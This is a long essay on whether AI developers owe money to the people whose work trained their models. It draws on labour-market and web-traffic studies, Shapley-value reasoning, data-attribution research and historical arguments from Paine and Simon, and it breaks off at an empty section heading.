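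A bank clerk who takes a penny from each of ten million accounts is a closer comparison for contributors who did lose a little. No customer would notice, and the clerk would be £100,000 richer. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* describes a debate over whether a negligible harm to each of many people could ever be as wrong as a substantial harm to one. Whatever the answer, the clerk should give back the money. The customers have a straightforward claim because each of them lost a penny. Contributors who lost nothing can ask only for restitution based on what the developer gained, not compensation.

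Parfit's case is more useful to an illustrator who has lost half her commissions. She can't point to one picture, hers or anyone else's, that made Midjourney good enough to replace her, because each picture made an imperceptible difference. But the developer copied all the pictures itself, like the torturer who turned a single victim's dial a thousand times, so it can't say, as each of Parfit's button-pressers could, that it did only a tiny part of the damage. This comparison matters only if people like the illustrator have lost money because of the copying.

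### Who has lost work

Economists usually study AI's effect on workers by comparing people whose work it can easily imitate with similar people whose work it can't, before and after a new product appears. A general slump should affect both groups, so any gap that opens between them is probably due to AI.

Freelance writers lost customers soon after ChatGPT's release. *Who is AI replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found that within eight months, advertisements for writing and coding jobs on a large freelancing website had fallen by 21 per cent compared with those for jobs that need manual skills. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, the data covered 1.4 million advertisements, and the fall was largest for writing, at about 30 per cent. Other measures give smaller losses. A research review, *AI and jobs* (2025), reports a study in which, after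 the release, freelance writers had 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 per cent less.

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, looked at the clients instead. Stevens works for Ramp, an American company that handles other businesses' spending. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution*, the share of that spending going to freelancing websites fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to AI model providers rose from zero to nearly 3 per cent. More than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped altogether. The figures start a year before ChatGPT appeared, so some of the fall may be unrelated to AI.

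Figures for the whole workforce are much less alarming. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) sorted occupations by how much of their work language models could do. Between December 2022 and August 2025, average weekly earnings rose by $105 in the more exposed half and by about $60 in the other. The more exposed occupations already paid better, so a larger rise in dollars isn't surprising, but there is no sign of a general collapse. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found that the results for artists were more consistent with an early change in their tasks than with immediate harm to their jobs and pay. Freelancers may suffer first because clients can drop them without dismissing anyone.

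The best evidence on illustrators comes from Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime and manga-style art. In October 2022 the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI had produced about 22 per cent of new illustrations on the site but only 4 per cent of new comics, because the generator couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) therefore compares illustrators with comic artists. Illustrators who didn't use AI posted 10.1 per cent fewer works than they otherwise would have, and those who linked to pages where they sold their work posted 14.3 per cent fewer. Viewers also bookmarked their pictures less often. The decline was steeper for illustrators who drew characters that AI users often generated, which suggests that competition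 caused it rather than general discouragement about AI. Uploads and bookmarks aren't income, but illustrators rely on them to find paying subscribers and commissions.

Goldberg and Lam measured sales at a large stock-image marketplace that began accepting AI pictures in December 2022 but kept them out of certain categories. Total sales rose by 82 per cent while sales of pictures made without AI fell by 28 per cent, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026). Surveys of artists vary more. In a Nikkei survey of about 300 Japanese visual creators, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22 per cent said that generative AI had reduced their income in the past year. A survey by the Freelance League of Japan put the figure at about 12 per cent, and 2.7 per cent had lost more than half their income, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese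 creatives loses income to generative AI*.

Translators began to lose work before generative AI existed. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States, where uptake of Google Translate varied after it became an app in 2010. Places that used it more employed fewer translators. An account of the study on Convoco estimates the loss at about 28,000 translating jobs that would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023. The decline has since become steeper. Translators' share of all American jobs is now almost 20 per cent below its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. Yamada reports that more than 40 per cent of translators in the Society of Authors survey said the value of their income had fallen.

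### Who has lost readers

Websites lose readers when people get answers from an AI system instead of visiting the sites. By mid-2026, Google was placing AI Overviews, short generated answers with links to sources, above the results of about 40 per cent of American searches. Google bases these answers on pages in its search index, so publishers object to this continuing use as well as to training.

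The strongest test is a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen, reported in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. In early 2026, more than 1,000 American volunteers installed a browser extension that hid Google's AI overviews from a random subset of them for two weeks. An overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 per cent. Publishers' overall losses are smaller, since many searches don't produce an overview and readers also arrive in other ways. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by the publishers' association Digital Content Next, in which the median publisher's visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10 per cent lower than a year earlier. Overviews can't explain all of the news industry's troubles. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that traffic to news sites had shifted downward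 after early 2023, more than a year before Google introduced overviews, and that at first the sites mainly lost people who came to them directly.

Wikipedia has lost a smaller share of its readers. Google introduced AI overviews to all American users in May 2024 but didn't yet show them by default in Germany or France. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search-engine visits to the English and German versions of about half a million articles, and to the English and French versions of a similar number. The English versions lost about 5 per cent of these visits relative to the others, or roughly 100 million a month. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the percentage loss among American readers was probably larger.

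Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent compared with similar forums in Russia and China, where ChatGPT isn't officially available. By contrast, Reddit, which has a data agreement with Google, gained comments and commenters when Google's AI overviews began linking to it. The volunteers on these forums weren't earning money from their answers, so they stand to lose the community they answered questions for rather than income.

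### Competition or use

Most of these people lost out to a finished product, and it is much harder to show that a developer's use of their own work caused the loss. Suppose a developer had trained its model on every translation it could find except one translator's. The model would be just as good, and she would lose the same customers. Yamada treats translators' fear of replacement and their anger that models were trained on their work without payment as separate complaints. A newcomer who has published nothing may have only the first complaint, and a retired translator only the second.

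Google's overviews provide a real version of this thought experiment. From 31 August 2026, following an order from the British competition regulator, any website in the world could remove its pages from overviews without losing its place in ordinary search results. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) examined 14,871 sites that seemed especially likely to leave because they already blocked AI companies' data-gathering programs. A week after the change, more than 99.5 per cent of them still appeared as sources in overviews, and there was no sign of an exodus by mid-November. Liu suggests this is probably because a site that leaves loses its place to a competitor. Agarwal and Sen point out that the overview appears above the results either way, so a site is unlikely to get its readers back by leaving. It loses them to Google's answer, and other sites can supply the material for that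 answer just as well.

A few losses do come from the use itself, such as what Wikimedia pays to handle the load on its servers. According to Noroozian and colleagues, automated programs account for 65 per cent of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic, and the bandwidth used to download its images, audio and video grew by 50 per cent between January 2024 and April 2025. Wikimedia would save the money it spends on serving these programs if they stopped using its sites.

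Translators can also lose pay directly because of their own past work, since agencies pay a lower rate for a new sentence that resembles one already in their translation memory. An artist whose style users request by name, as they did Greg Rutkowski's, can argue that imitation would be much harder if the model had never been trained on the artist's pictures. These people can ask for compensation, but they are a small minority of contributors.

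Everyone else can try answering as a group. If developers had left out every translator who hadn't agreed, their models would probably have translated worse, and translators as a whole would probably have kept more of their customers. The group can therefore have lost customers because its work was used, even though each translator would have lost just as many if only her own work had been left out. Judge Chhabria's worry in *Kadrey* about a flood of competing works also makes most sense as a worry about authors in general.

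As with the magazine that replaced its illustrator, this answer works only if a model trained on permitted material would have taken fewer customers. Yamada cites research suggesting that fairly small amounts of paired text can improve a language model's translations. Government documents exist in many languages, and developers could have paid some translators for the rest. If that would have been enough, translators as a group lost nothing when developers used their work without permission. News publishers have a better case because older texts and government documents can't replace current reporting. Agarwal and Sen mention research suggesting that AI answers would get worse if good publishers withheld their work together. Liu thinks payment or collective bargaining would help publishers more than a right for each site to opt out.

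Even a successful group claim wouldn't show that competition is wrong. Translators have no right to keep their customers, just as weavers had none. But if each translator had a right to refuse the use of their work for training, and the developer ignored it, the lost customers are part of the damage the developer caused, and the group can demand compensation. If no translator had that right, the group has suffered only the ordinary effects of a new technology.

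The group would also have to decide whom to pay. Paying according to past work would give the retired translator more than the newcomer, who needs it more. Paying according to lost income would give the newcomer more, but that would be help for people in difficulty rather than repayment for what they supplied. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) treat the displacement of creative workers as a cost that AI companies shift onto others, much like higher electricity bills for people living near data centres. On that approach, the newcomer's loss counts as much as anyone's, but it is not an argument for restitution.

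### Have contributors been repaid as users?

Developers can also argue that contributors have received something in return. Anyone who once posted a recipe can now ask a chatbot for legal information or a translation, often for free. Many professional creators use the technology too. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Adobe in which 86 per cent of 16,000 creators in eight countries said they used generative AI.

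Customers have clearly benefited in some markets. Goldberg and Lam found that the quality of the stock images on sale rose by 10 per cent on their own measure, and the growth in total sales suggests that buyers found more pictures they wanted. The benefit to readers is less clear. The number of new e-books on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, according to the NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, but a count of titles doesn't show that people are reading better books. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced visits to websites, and people who saw them were no more satisfied with their searches than people who didn't.

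The argument works well against a claim for compensation from someone who posted a recipe, because that person lost nothing and gained a useful tool. It is weaker against a claim for restitution, because a debtor can't normally repay in a form the creditor never agreed to. If the person who took your van gave everybody in your street a free lift, including you, you could still ask for the £80. Similarly, people who contributed nothing get the same chatbot on the same terms as contributors, and anyone who wants the better version has to pay for it. Hume's objection to the Edinburgh builder also applies to the developer, who is asking for credit for a benefit that nobody ordered.

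Using AI doesn't show that a creator accepts it as payment either. An illustrator can use an image generator because her competitors do and still think that its developer owes her money. When the British government consulted the public on copyright and AI, 88 per cent of those who replied through its online form wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3 per cent supported the government's preference, which was to let developers train on work unless its owner opted out. Neither the 88 per cent nor Adobe's 86 per cent is a reliable guide to creators in general, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer a consultation, and Adobe sells AI tools to the people it surveyed.

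The people who have lost the most may also keep the least of the benefit. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who find work through online platforms. Most of them used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. AI let them finish jobs faster, but their clients had the same tools and began to base the price on the shorter time, so the savings went to the clients. The Japanese creators who lost income to AI also described clients demanding that they use AI, work faster and charge less. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is, and few studies have looked at what clients pay.

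## Does a debt arise if no one person's work was needed?

A translation model would be just as good without any one translator's work, so a translator can seldom prove that she lost customers because developers used her work. Developers can use the same fact to argue that they owe her no restitution, since they gained nothing from her work and have nothing to give back.

Meta used this argument in *Kadrey*. In a brief, Meta (2025) called any one book's contribution to a model's performance "infinitesimally small and negligible", and concluded that no market for the authors' books as training data could form. One of its expert witnesses found that a single book changed a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06 per cent, which the witness considered no different from noise.

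In an April 2025 blog post, Vincent, a computer scientist who studies the value of data, agreed with the researcher Lucas Beyer that figures like this one need many caveats. They depend on the size of the model, the length of training and the choice of tests, and scores vary from one experiment to the next. So the experiment shows that one book's effect was too small to detect, not that it was zero. Still, one book among millions probably adds next to nothing, and authors can't base a claim on the hope that a better experiment would find a larger effect.

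Meta's brief also warned that the authors' demands would create "insurmountable barriers" to getting the huge amount of text that a useful model needs. On this account, Meta could do without any one book but not without the texts as a whole. Both claims can be true, but if they are, Meta's not needing any particular author doesn't show that it gained nothing from authors.

### Three writers and £90

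Suppose a developer builds a small writing tool from texts by Amir, Beth and Carol. One writer's text isn't enough to make the tool work. Any two are enough, and the third adds nothing. The tool is worth £90.

*Leave-one-out value* is how much worse the result would be without one contribution but with all the others. If *v* stands for the worth of what a group of writers can produce, Amir's leave-one-out value is

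v(Amir, Beth, Carol) − v(Beth, Carol) = £90 − £90 = £0

Beth's and Carol's are also £0.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a contributor's average addition to the result over every order in which the contributors could have joined. For contributor *i*, the formula is

φᵢ = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(P and i) − v(P)]

Here *n* is the number of contributors and *n!* is the number of orders in which they could join, which is six for three people. *P* is the group that joined before *i* in a given order, and Σ means adding up the results for all the orders. In the example, whoever joins second turns a useless text into a working tool and so adds the whole £90.

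| Order of joining | Amir adds | Beth adds | Carol adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir, Beth, Carol | £0 | £90 | £0 |
| Amir, Carol, Beth | £0 | £0 | £90 |
| Beth, Amir, Carol | £90 | £0 | £0 |
| Beth, Carol, Amir | £0 | £0 | £90 |
| Carol, Amir, Beth | £90 | £0 | £0 |
| Carol, Beth, Amir | £0 | £90 | £0 |
| Average | £30 | £30 | £30 |

The three leave-one-out values add up to £0, although the tool is worth £90 and would not exist without the writers. The developer can tell Amir that the other two would have been enough, then say the same to Beth and Carol. Each statement is true, but together they can't justify paying nothing, because the developer relies on Beth's and Carol's texts to reject Amir's claim and then rejects their claims too.

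This happens whenever training data contain more than one item that does the same job. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves it for a model that needs at least one example of each kind of thing. If the data contain two or more examples of every kind, every leave-one-out value is zero, while the Shapley values split the worth of each kind equally among its examples. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) tests a dataset in which only three items had a nonzero leave-one-out value. Adding a copy of every item reduced all the leave-one-out values to zero, but most of the Shapley-type values remained.

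Training data often contains multiple copies of the same work. If what a developer owed depended on leave-one-out value, a novelist could lose her claim because a pirate website had posted a second copy of her book.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose that developers share revenue with copyright owners according to Shapley values. The Shapley value is the only measure that meets four conditions:

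- The shares add up to the whole.
- Contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the contributors earn money from two products, each person's total share is the sum of the shares in the two.

Other measures relax these conditions. One of them, the Banzhaf value, is the subject of *Data Banzhaf* (2022) and averages what a person adds to each possible group of the others. Amir adds £0 on his own, £90 to Beth alone, £90 to Carol alone and £0 to the two together, so his value is £45. The three writers' values add up to £135, which is more than the tool is worth. The excess doesn't matter for ranking data from best to worst, but it does for dividing up money.

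Shapley values have their own problems. If a fourth person posts a copy of Amir's text under another name, the copyist gets a share. The result also depends on who counts as a contributor, and the £30 shares were calculated as if the developer did nothing. If the developer's work is essential too, it completes the tool whenever it joins third or last, which happens in half of all orders. Its Shapley value is then £45, and each writer's falls to £15. So the method shows that the writers contributed something, but not that anyone owes them £30.

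### Two marksmen

Suppose two marksmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither marksman is excused by the fact that the man would have died anyway, because that would excuse them both, and then nobody would be responsible for his death.

Philosophers call a death like this overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. Similarly, when two fires merge and burn down a house, American law generally holds someone who carelessly started one of them liable if that fire alone would have destroyed the house. Whether something would have happened without a person is therefore a poor test of whether that person helped to bring it about.

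One bullet can be enough to kill, but no single book is enough to make a model, and Amir's text wasn't enough by itself either. Some legal theorists use a test that covers both cases, asking whether something was a necessary part of a group of causes that were sufficient together. Amir's text passes because it was enough together with Beth's, and hers alone was not. Each marksman's bullet passes because it was enough by itself. An ordinary book passes too, because we could pick a collection of texts just large enough to bring a model up to a certain standard, and the collection would fall slightly short without the book. A page of gibberish that makes every model worse would fail.

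But causing something isn't enough to create a debt. The marksmen are guilty because killing is wrong, while someone who warms a neighbour's house by heating her own is owed nothing for it. The comparison with the marksmen rules out the excuse that no one person's work was needed, but contributors still need one of the earlier grounds for a claim, such as piracy, a broken understanding or unjust enrichment.

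### Leaving out a whole kind of work

Vincent objects mainly that the 0.06 per cent figure treats every author as acting alone. The opposite extreme would be to treat all the world's creators as one group and credit it with everything a model can do. He argues that no technical method can determine which grouping is right, because that depends on how well creators can act together. He recommends measuring the value of whole industries or groups of firms rather than of individual people or books.

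Meta valued books as a class. Judge Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes an employee who called books the best resource the staff could think of. Books are long, consistent and usually well written, so they help a model work with long passages. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, so the company presumably expected to gain from using books. Meta found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the rights it needed, and in 2023 it decided to use a shadow library instead.

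Meta won the case, but not because each book was worth so little. Chhabria held that authors had no right to the market for training licences, whether or not one existed. On competition from AI-written books, he said judges should compare today's models with models trained without copyrighted books, not with a world without models. He expected a model trained only on public-domain books to lag significantly behind.

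For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), researchers gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources and trained two models on it, each with seven billion parameters. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a smaller model, trained on the same collection, that beat other open models of about its size on standard language tests.

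However, Llama 1 and 2 both date from 2023, and openly licensed text has done less well in comparisons with better datasets. For *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), researchers trained small models on a range of datasets. Two openly licensed collections, including the one used to train the Common Pile models, did worse than every carefully filtered web collection at every scale. A third, MixtureVitae, nearly matched a leading web collection on average, but almost entirely because of two tests that reward practice with question-and-answer material. On the other nine tests, the web collection scored 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59. The researchers concluded that a licence alone doesn't predict performance, because the choice, filtering and mixture of texts also matter.

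The effect also varies by subject. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) tested models trained without pages from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect them. Models with 1.5 billion parameters lost almost nothing in general knowledge, but did worse on biomedical questions when the training data excluded major publishers. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compared a small model fine-tuned only on permissively licensed articles with one fine-tuned on all the articles. The first was 1.2 percentage points less accurate, but it had only 1,431 articles to learn from instead of 2,657, so the gap may reflect the number of articles rather than their quality.

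The amount of openly licensed text also varies by language. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest collection of openly licensed German text to date, at about 155 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is less than a sixth of the trillion tokens used in the smaller of the two Common Pile training runs.

All these models are small, so the results don't show how well a leading developer could do without unlicensed text. According to a Meta planning document from the *Kadrey* case, an advanced model needs tens of trillions of high-quality tokens. Openly licensed collections fall well short of that. For everyday English and modest models, though, the evidence supports developers. They could have managed without most of the unlicensed web, so they gained fairly little from using it. Medical publishers have a stronger case, and so do writers in languages with little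 openly licensed text.

Developers can also fill gaps with synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model, released in December 2024, largely on synthetic text, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its teacher. This shows that a developer can train a model without directly copying most people's work. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on enormous amounts of human writing, and Phi-4, like any distilled model, depended indirectly on its teacher's training data. Synthetic data would support the objection better if the teacher had been trained only on text that its developer had permission to use.

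Openly licensed text also comes from people. Without the work of Wikipedia's editors, government writers and free-software programmers, the Common Pile would be much smaller. Researchers can leave out any one class of contributors and still build a working model, as the developer could with Amir, Beth or Carol, but they can't leave out every class at once.

### What attribution methods can measure

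Data attribution is the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular training data. A developer that wanted to pay contributors by Shapley value would depend on it.

According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026), attribution can mean different things. A program can search for existing texts that resemble a model's answer. People find this easy to understand, but a resemblance doesn't show that the model relied on the text. A developer could also publish a list of the works it used, which would take little effort, but commercial developers don't. Writers who suspect a developer used their book have to look for signs themselves, for example by asking the model to complete a passage.

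Neither approach measures how much a work contributed. That requires causal methods, which estimate how the model would have differed without the work. The most direct method is to retrain the model without it. To calculate exact Shapley values, researchers would have to train a model on every possible group of contributors. Three writers form eight groups, counting the empty one, and thirty form more than a billion. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes faster approximations.

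Retraining is feasible when there are few owners. Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on paintings by artists other than Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of those four painters' work. The painter whose style a new picture resembled received the largest share of the credit for it. They ran a similar test with a small language model and five bodies of text. Medical abstracts received the most credit for a passage from a medical abstract. The proceedings of the European Parliament, much of which are not in English, had a negative value, meaning they made the model worse at this task. Wang and colleagues think their scheme would work best with a handful of large owners, because a very small source's share would be tiny and unreliable.

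For larger numbers of documents, researchers often use influence functions, which estimate from the finished model how its answer would shift if one document had counted for slightly more or less in training. This avoids retraining, but the estimates are rough. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing or reweighting the data.

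In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on questions with known answers. They invented facts, such as a computer function that always returns the same value, and wrote documents that taught them to a four-billion-parameter model. Only those documents could have taught the model the facts, so a good method should pick them out.

When each fact appeared in only one document, a method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents. When each fact appeared in fifty documents, it found fewer than 10 per cent. Another method's success rate fell from 70 to 45 per cent. A simple keyword search did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents.

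Part of the trouble is that the standard calculation gives little weight to words the model already predicts confidently. If the model is 99 per cent sure of a word, the word's score shrinks to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. So the method overlooks the passages the model has learned best. When Yu and colleagues corrected for this and counted only the most telling words in each document, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. But they used artificial facts and a small model, and retraining a large model to check attribution costs too much.

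*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. For example, a developer could choose one that finds almost no influence, while a publisher could choose one that finds more.

Measuring whole groups suits the claims better. *GUDA* (2026) estimates how an image generator would change if it had never learned from a whole group of pictures, such as those in one artistic style. It does this by making a trained model "unlearn" the group, which avoids full retraining. Illustrators as a group could use such a result, though it wouldn't show how to divide the money among them.

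Currently, nobody can reliably say what one novel contributed to a leading chatbot. That makes it very hard to divide a payment precisely, but it doesn't justify paying nothing. A merchant who mixes a hundred farmers' grain in one silo can't keep the proceeds just because nobody can tell whose grain is whose.

### Would a rival have built the same model?

A developer can also say that its own actions made no difference. If OpenAI had never scraped the web, another company would have trained a similar model on the same text. This is probably true, since Google and Anthropic both opened chatbots to the public within a year of ChatGPT's release.

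An illustrator who wants compensation for lost commissions has to take this argument seriously, because she might have lost them to the rival's product anyway. But if the rival had used her pictures in the same way, she would have had the same claim against it. She would be in the position of the marksmen's victim, with each company excusing itself by pointing to the other. The argument is stronger if the rival would have used only pictures it had permission to use, because she would then have lost the commissions to ordinary competition.

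The argument is much weaker against restitution, which concerns what the developer gained. Suppose the person who took your van proves that a neighbour would otherwise have taken it that weekend. You would have been without the van either way, but you would still expect the £80 from the person who took it, because they had the benefit of using it.

A developer that uses leave-one-out reasoning to dismiss authors' claims undermines its own claim to the profits, because it can't fairly exempt itself from that reasoning. Developers usually justify keeping the profits by saying that they created the product and took the risks. But if a rival would have released something similar a few months later, then by the same reasoning the developer only made such a product available a few months sooner.

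If foreign companies would train on the same text regardless, an American ban might leave contributors no better off, which is one reason to prefer a duty to pay over a ban. But this argument is about how to regulate future models, not whether a company should keep what it has already gained.

### Should pay follow what each person adds?

Developers' own staff and investors are mostly replaceable too. A large AI company could lose almost any one engineer without noticeably affecting its next model, and if one investor had declined to buy shares, another would probably have bought them. Suppose that Amir, Beth and Carol's tool also needs any two of three engineers. All six people have a leave-one-out value of £0, so by that measure nobody seems to have contributed to the £90 tool, but each has a Shapley value of £15.

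Nobody concludes that engineers should work for nothing just because no single engineer was needed. A developer can reply that it pays engineers because they agreed on a salary and would not have worked without one, whereas the authors had finished their books long before. That is a fair account of why engineers get paid, but it depends on agreement, not on whether any one of them was needed. The authors' complaint is that nobody asked for their agreement.

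An economist might answer that pay does tend to follow what one more person adds. Employers generally won't pay a worker more than an extra worker brings in, so people who are easy to replace have little power to demand more. On this view, one more novel is worth almost nothing to a developer that already has millions, so the right price for it is close to zero.

This is how markets work, but it is a poor measure of what buyers gain. A litre of tap water costs next to nothing because there is so much of it, yet a city gains a great deal from its water. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, point out that information has this problem in an extreme form. Copying it costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero no matter how useful it is or how much it cost to produce. Societies have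 often stepped in to prevent this, for example through copyright and public funding for research. Vincent and colleagues want creators to bargain in groups, which would also make leave-one-out values less relevant, since a group is much harder to replace than one member.

Other standards for payment don't depend on how much one more book adds. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, start from what it would cost to pay people to write the text afresh. People also often pay for effort. If the organiser of a sixty-person choir had promised to share the ticket takings, no singer would accept that she was owed nothing because the concert would have sounded the same without her. But the singers agreed to perform together and expected a share, unlike most contributors to AI, so the example supports treating contributors equally more than it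 proves a debt to them.

Restitution gives a more definite answer, because it is based on what the use of something was worth. The person who took your van didn't need yours in particular. There may have been ten others in the street that would have been just as useful. You can still ask for £80, because the only proper way to get another van was to hire one.

The same reasoning applies to books. If a developer tells Beth that it could have used Carol's novel instead, that helps its case only if it was free to use Carol's. If it would have needed Carol's permission too, the claim just moves from Beth to Carol. The fair comparison is with text the developer could have used with everyone's permission, either because it was free for anyone to use or because the developer had paid for it. Wang and colleagues use this comparison in one version of their scheme, which credits copyright owners only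 for what their work adds to a model trained on public-domain data.

This comparison gives Beth no new claim. If authors have no right to be asked about training, the developer was free to use her novel and doesn't need to argue that it was replaceable. If authors do have that right, the developer could have avoided her claim by using a public-domain novel instead.

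## Is the debt owed to contributors or to everyone?

A developer that trained a model only on public-domain books would have no living author to pay, but the model would still depend on what earlier people left behind, including Herman Melville's novels, the English language and the mathematics that makes training possible. Some philosophers and economists think everyone alive has a claim to the wealth that comes from this inheritance, because no living person made it. Senator Bernie Sanders has used this argument to support a bill in the US Congress.

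If they are right, living contributors are partly debtors themselves. Even Goetze argues that artists work with language, stories and techniques that are free for all to use, and a novelist invented very little of this material.

### Paine's ground rent

Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, applied an early version of the argument to farmland in *Agrarian Justice*, which he wrote in the winter of 1795–96. He argued that the uncultivated earth belonged to the whole human race because nobody had made it. Cultivation then made the land ten times as valuable, and Paine thought that the people who did this work deserved the value they had added. But the improvement couldn't be separated from the land itself, so whoever owned the improvement ended up owning the land too, and everyone else lost their share without compensation. Paine concluded that landowners owe the community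 a "ground-rent".

Paine wanted a national fund to pay £15 to everybody who turned 21, which would help a young couple buy a cow and some tools, and £10 a year to everybody over 50. He called the money "not charity but a right", and the rich would receive it too, because it replaced an inheritance that belonged to every person.

The fund would take a tenth of what people left when they died, and more when the property went to distant relatives or strangers. Paine calculated the sums for England using Prime Minister William Pitt's estimate that the nation's wealth was £1.3 billion. If property passed to new owners about once every thirty years, some £43 million would change hands annually, and the fund would collect nearly £5.7 million. That would pay 400,000 older people and 90,000 young ones, and leave about £300,000 for younger people who were blind or lame.

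Paine blamed the system landowners had been born into, not the landowners themselves, so his ground rent is more like Dr. Alice's fee than damages for theft. But his argument about land doesn't transfer easily to AI, because the soil was there before anybody worked it, whereas people made nearly all the training data. By Paine's reasoning, a forum post is entirely improvement and belongs to whoever wrote it.

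Paine's second argument fits AI better. He called personal property, such as money and goods, "the effect of society", and wrote that a man alone on an island or a whole continent of his own couldn't become rich. He concluded that anyone who accumulates more than their own hands produce owes some of it back to society. He didn't try to calculate how much, and applied the same tenth to money and goods as to land.

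### From land to knowledge

Later writers thought society's contribution was mainly knowledge. In 1935 the Oxford economist G. D. H. Cole described a country's productive power as the joint result of people's current effort and a "social heritage of inventiveness and skill". BIEN, a network that promotes unconditional payments to everyone, quotes the passage in *A short history of the Basic Income idea*. Cole wanted the state to pay each citizen a "social dividend" from this heritage, with only the remainder going to reward work. According to Van Trier (2018), in *From James Meade's 'Social Dividend' to 'State Bonus'*, Cole expected the dividend to become larger than most people's wages. He thought people would still work because they would want small luxuries as much as ever.

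In *UBI and Flat Tax*, Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of AI research, compares average incomes in rich and poor countries. He doubts that laziness explains much of the gap and attributes most of it to inherited "social capital", chiefly stored knowledge such as technology and the skills of running organisations and governments. He concludes that social capital produces about 90 per cent of income in countries like the United States, so in principle a 90 per cent tax would return that money to its "real owners".

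Simon thought an income tax of 70 per cent would be enough. About half of the revenue would fund all existing government programmes, and the rest would give each American around $8,000 a year. People would keep 30 per cent of their income, three times the tenth he thought they had earned by themselves.

Alperovitz and Daly instead compare the present with the past. In *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an extract from their 2008 book *Unjust Deserts*, they write that an hour's work produces about fifteen times as much as it did in 1870, though people are no cleverer and work no harder. An engineer today can use solutions that other engineers found over the past century. They also cite the economist Robert Solow, who attributed nearly 90 per cent of American productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 to technical change. The publisher's summary of the book attributes up to 90 per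 cent of current output to inherited knowledge. According to a review of the book in Dollars & Sense, they add that people depend more on this inheritance as their society becomes more advanced. If so, AI developers would be among the most dependent.

The 90 per cent figure overstates how much income should be credited to the inheritance. Suppose a worker earns £100 a day in a rich country and would earn £10 for the same effort in a country with little stored knowledge. Simon's method credits the inheritance with the £90 difference. But knowledge that nobody uses produces nothing, so the same method credits the worker with the whole £100. The credits add up to £190 for £100 of income. This is the same leave-one-out problem as with Amir, Beth and Carol, except that their credits added up to too little.

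Shapley's method averages what the worker and the inheritance each add in the two possible orders. If the worker comes first, the worker adds £10 and the inheritance then adds £90. If the inheritance comes first, it adds nothing and the worker adds £100. The averages are £55 for the worker and £45 for the inheritance. The inheritance's share is still large, but it applies to nearly everyone's income, not just an AI company's.

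Even an exact figure wouldn't show that anybody owes anything. Isaac Newton published his mechanics for anyone who could use it, including engineers who later got rich. An AI developer can say that it is one of the heirs to such work. If your grandmother leaves her library to the whole family and you write a bestseller with its help, you don't owe your cousins a share of the royalties, though they would have a complaint if you had taken the books for yourself.

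### Is AI a new enclosure?

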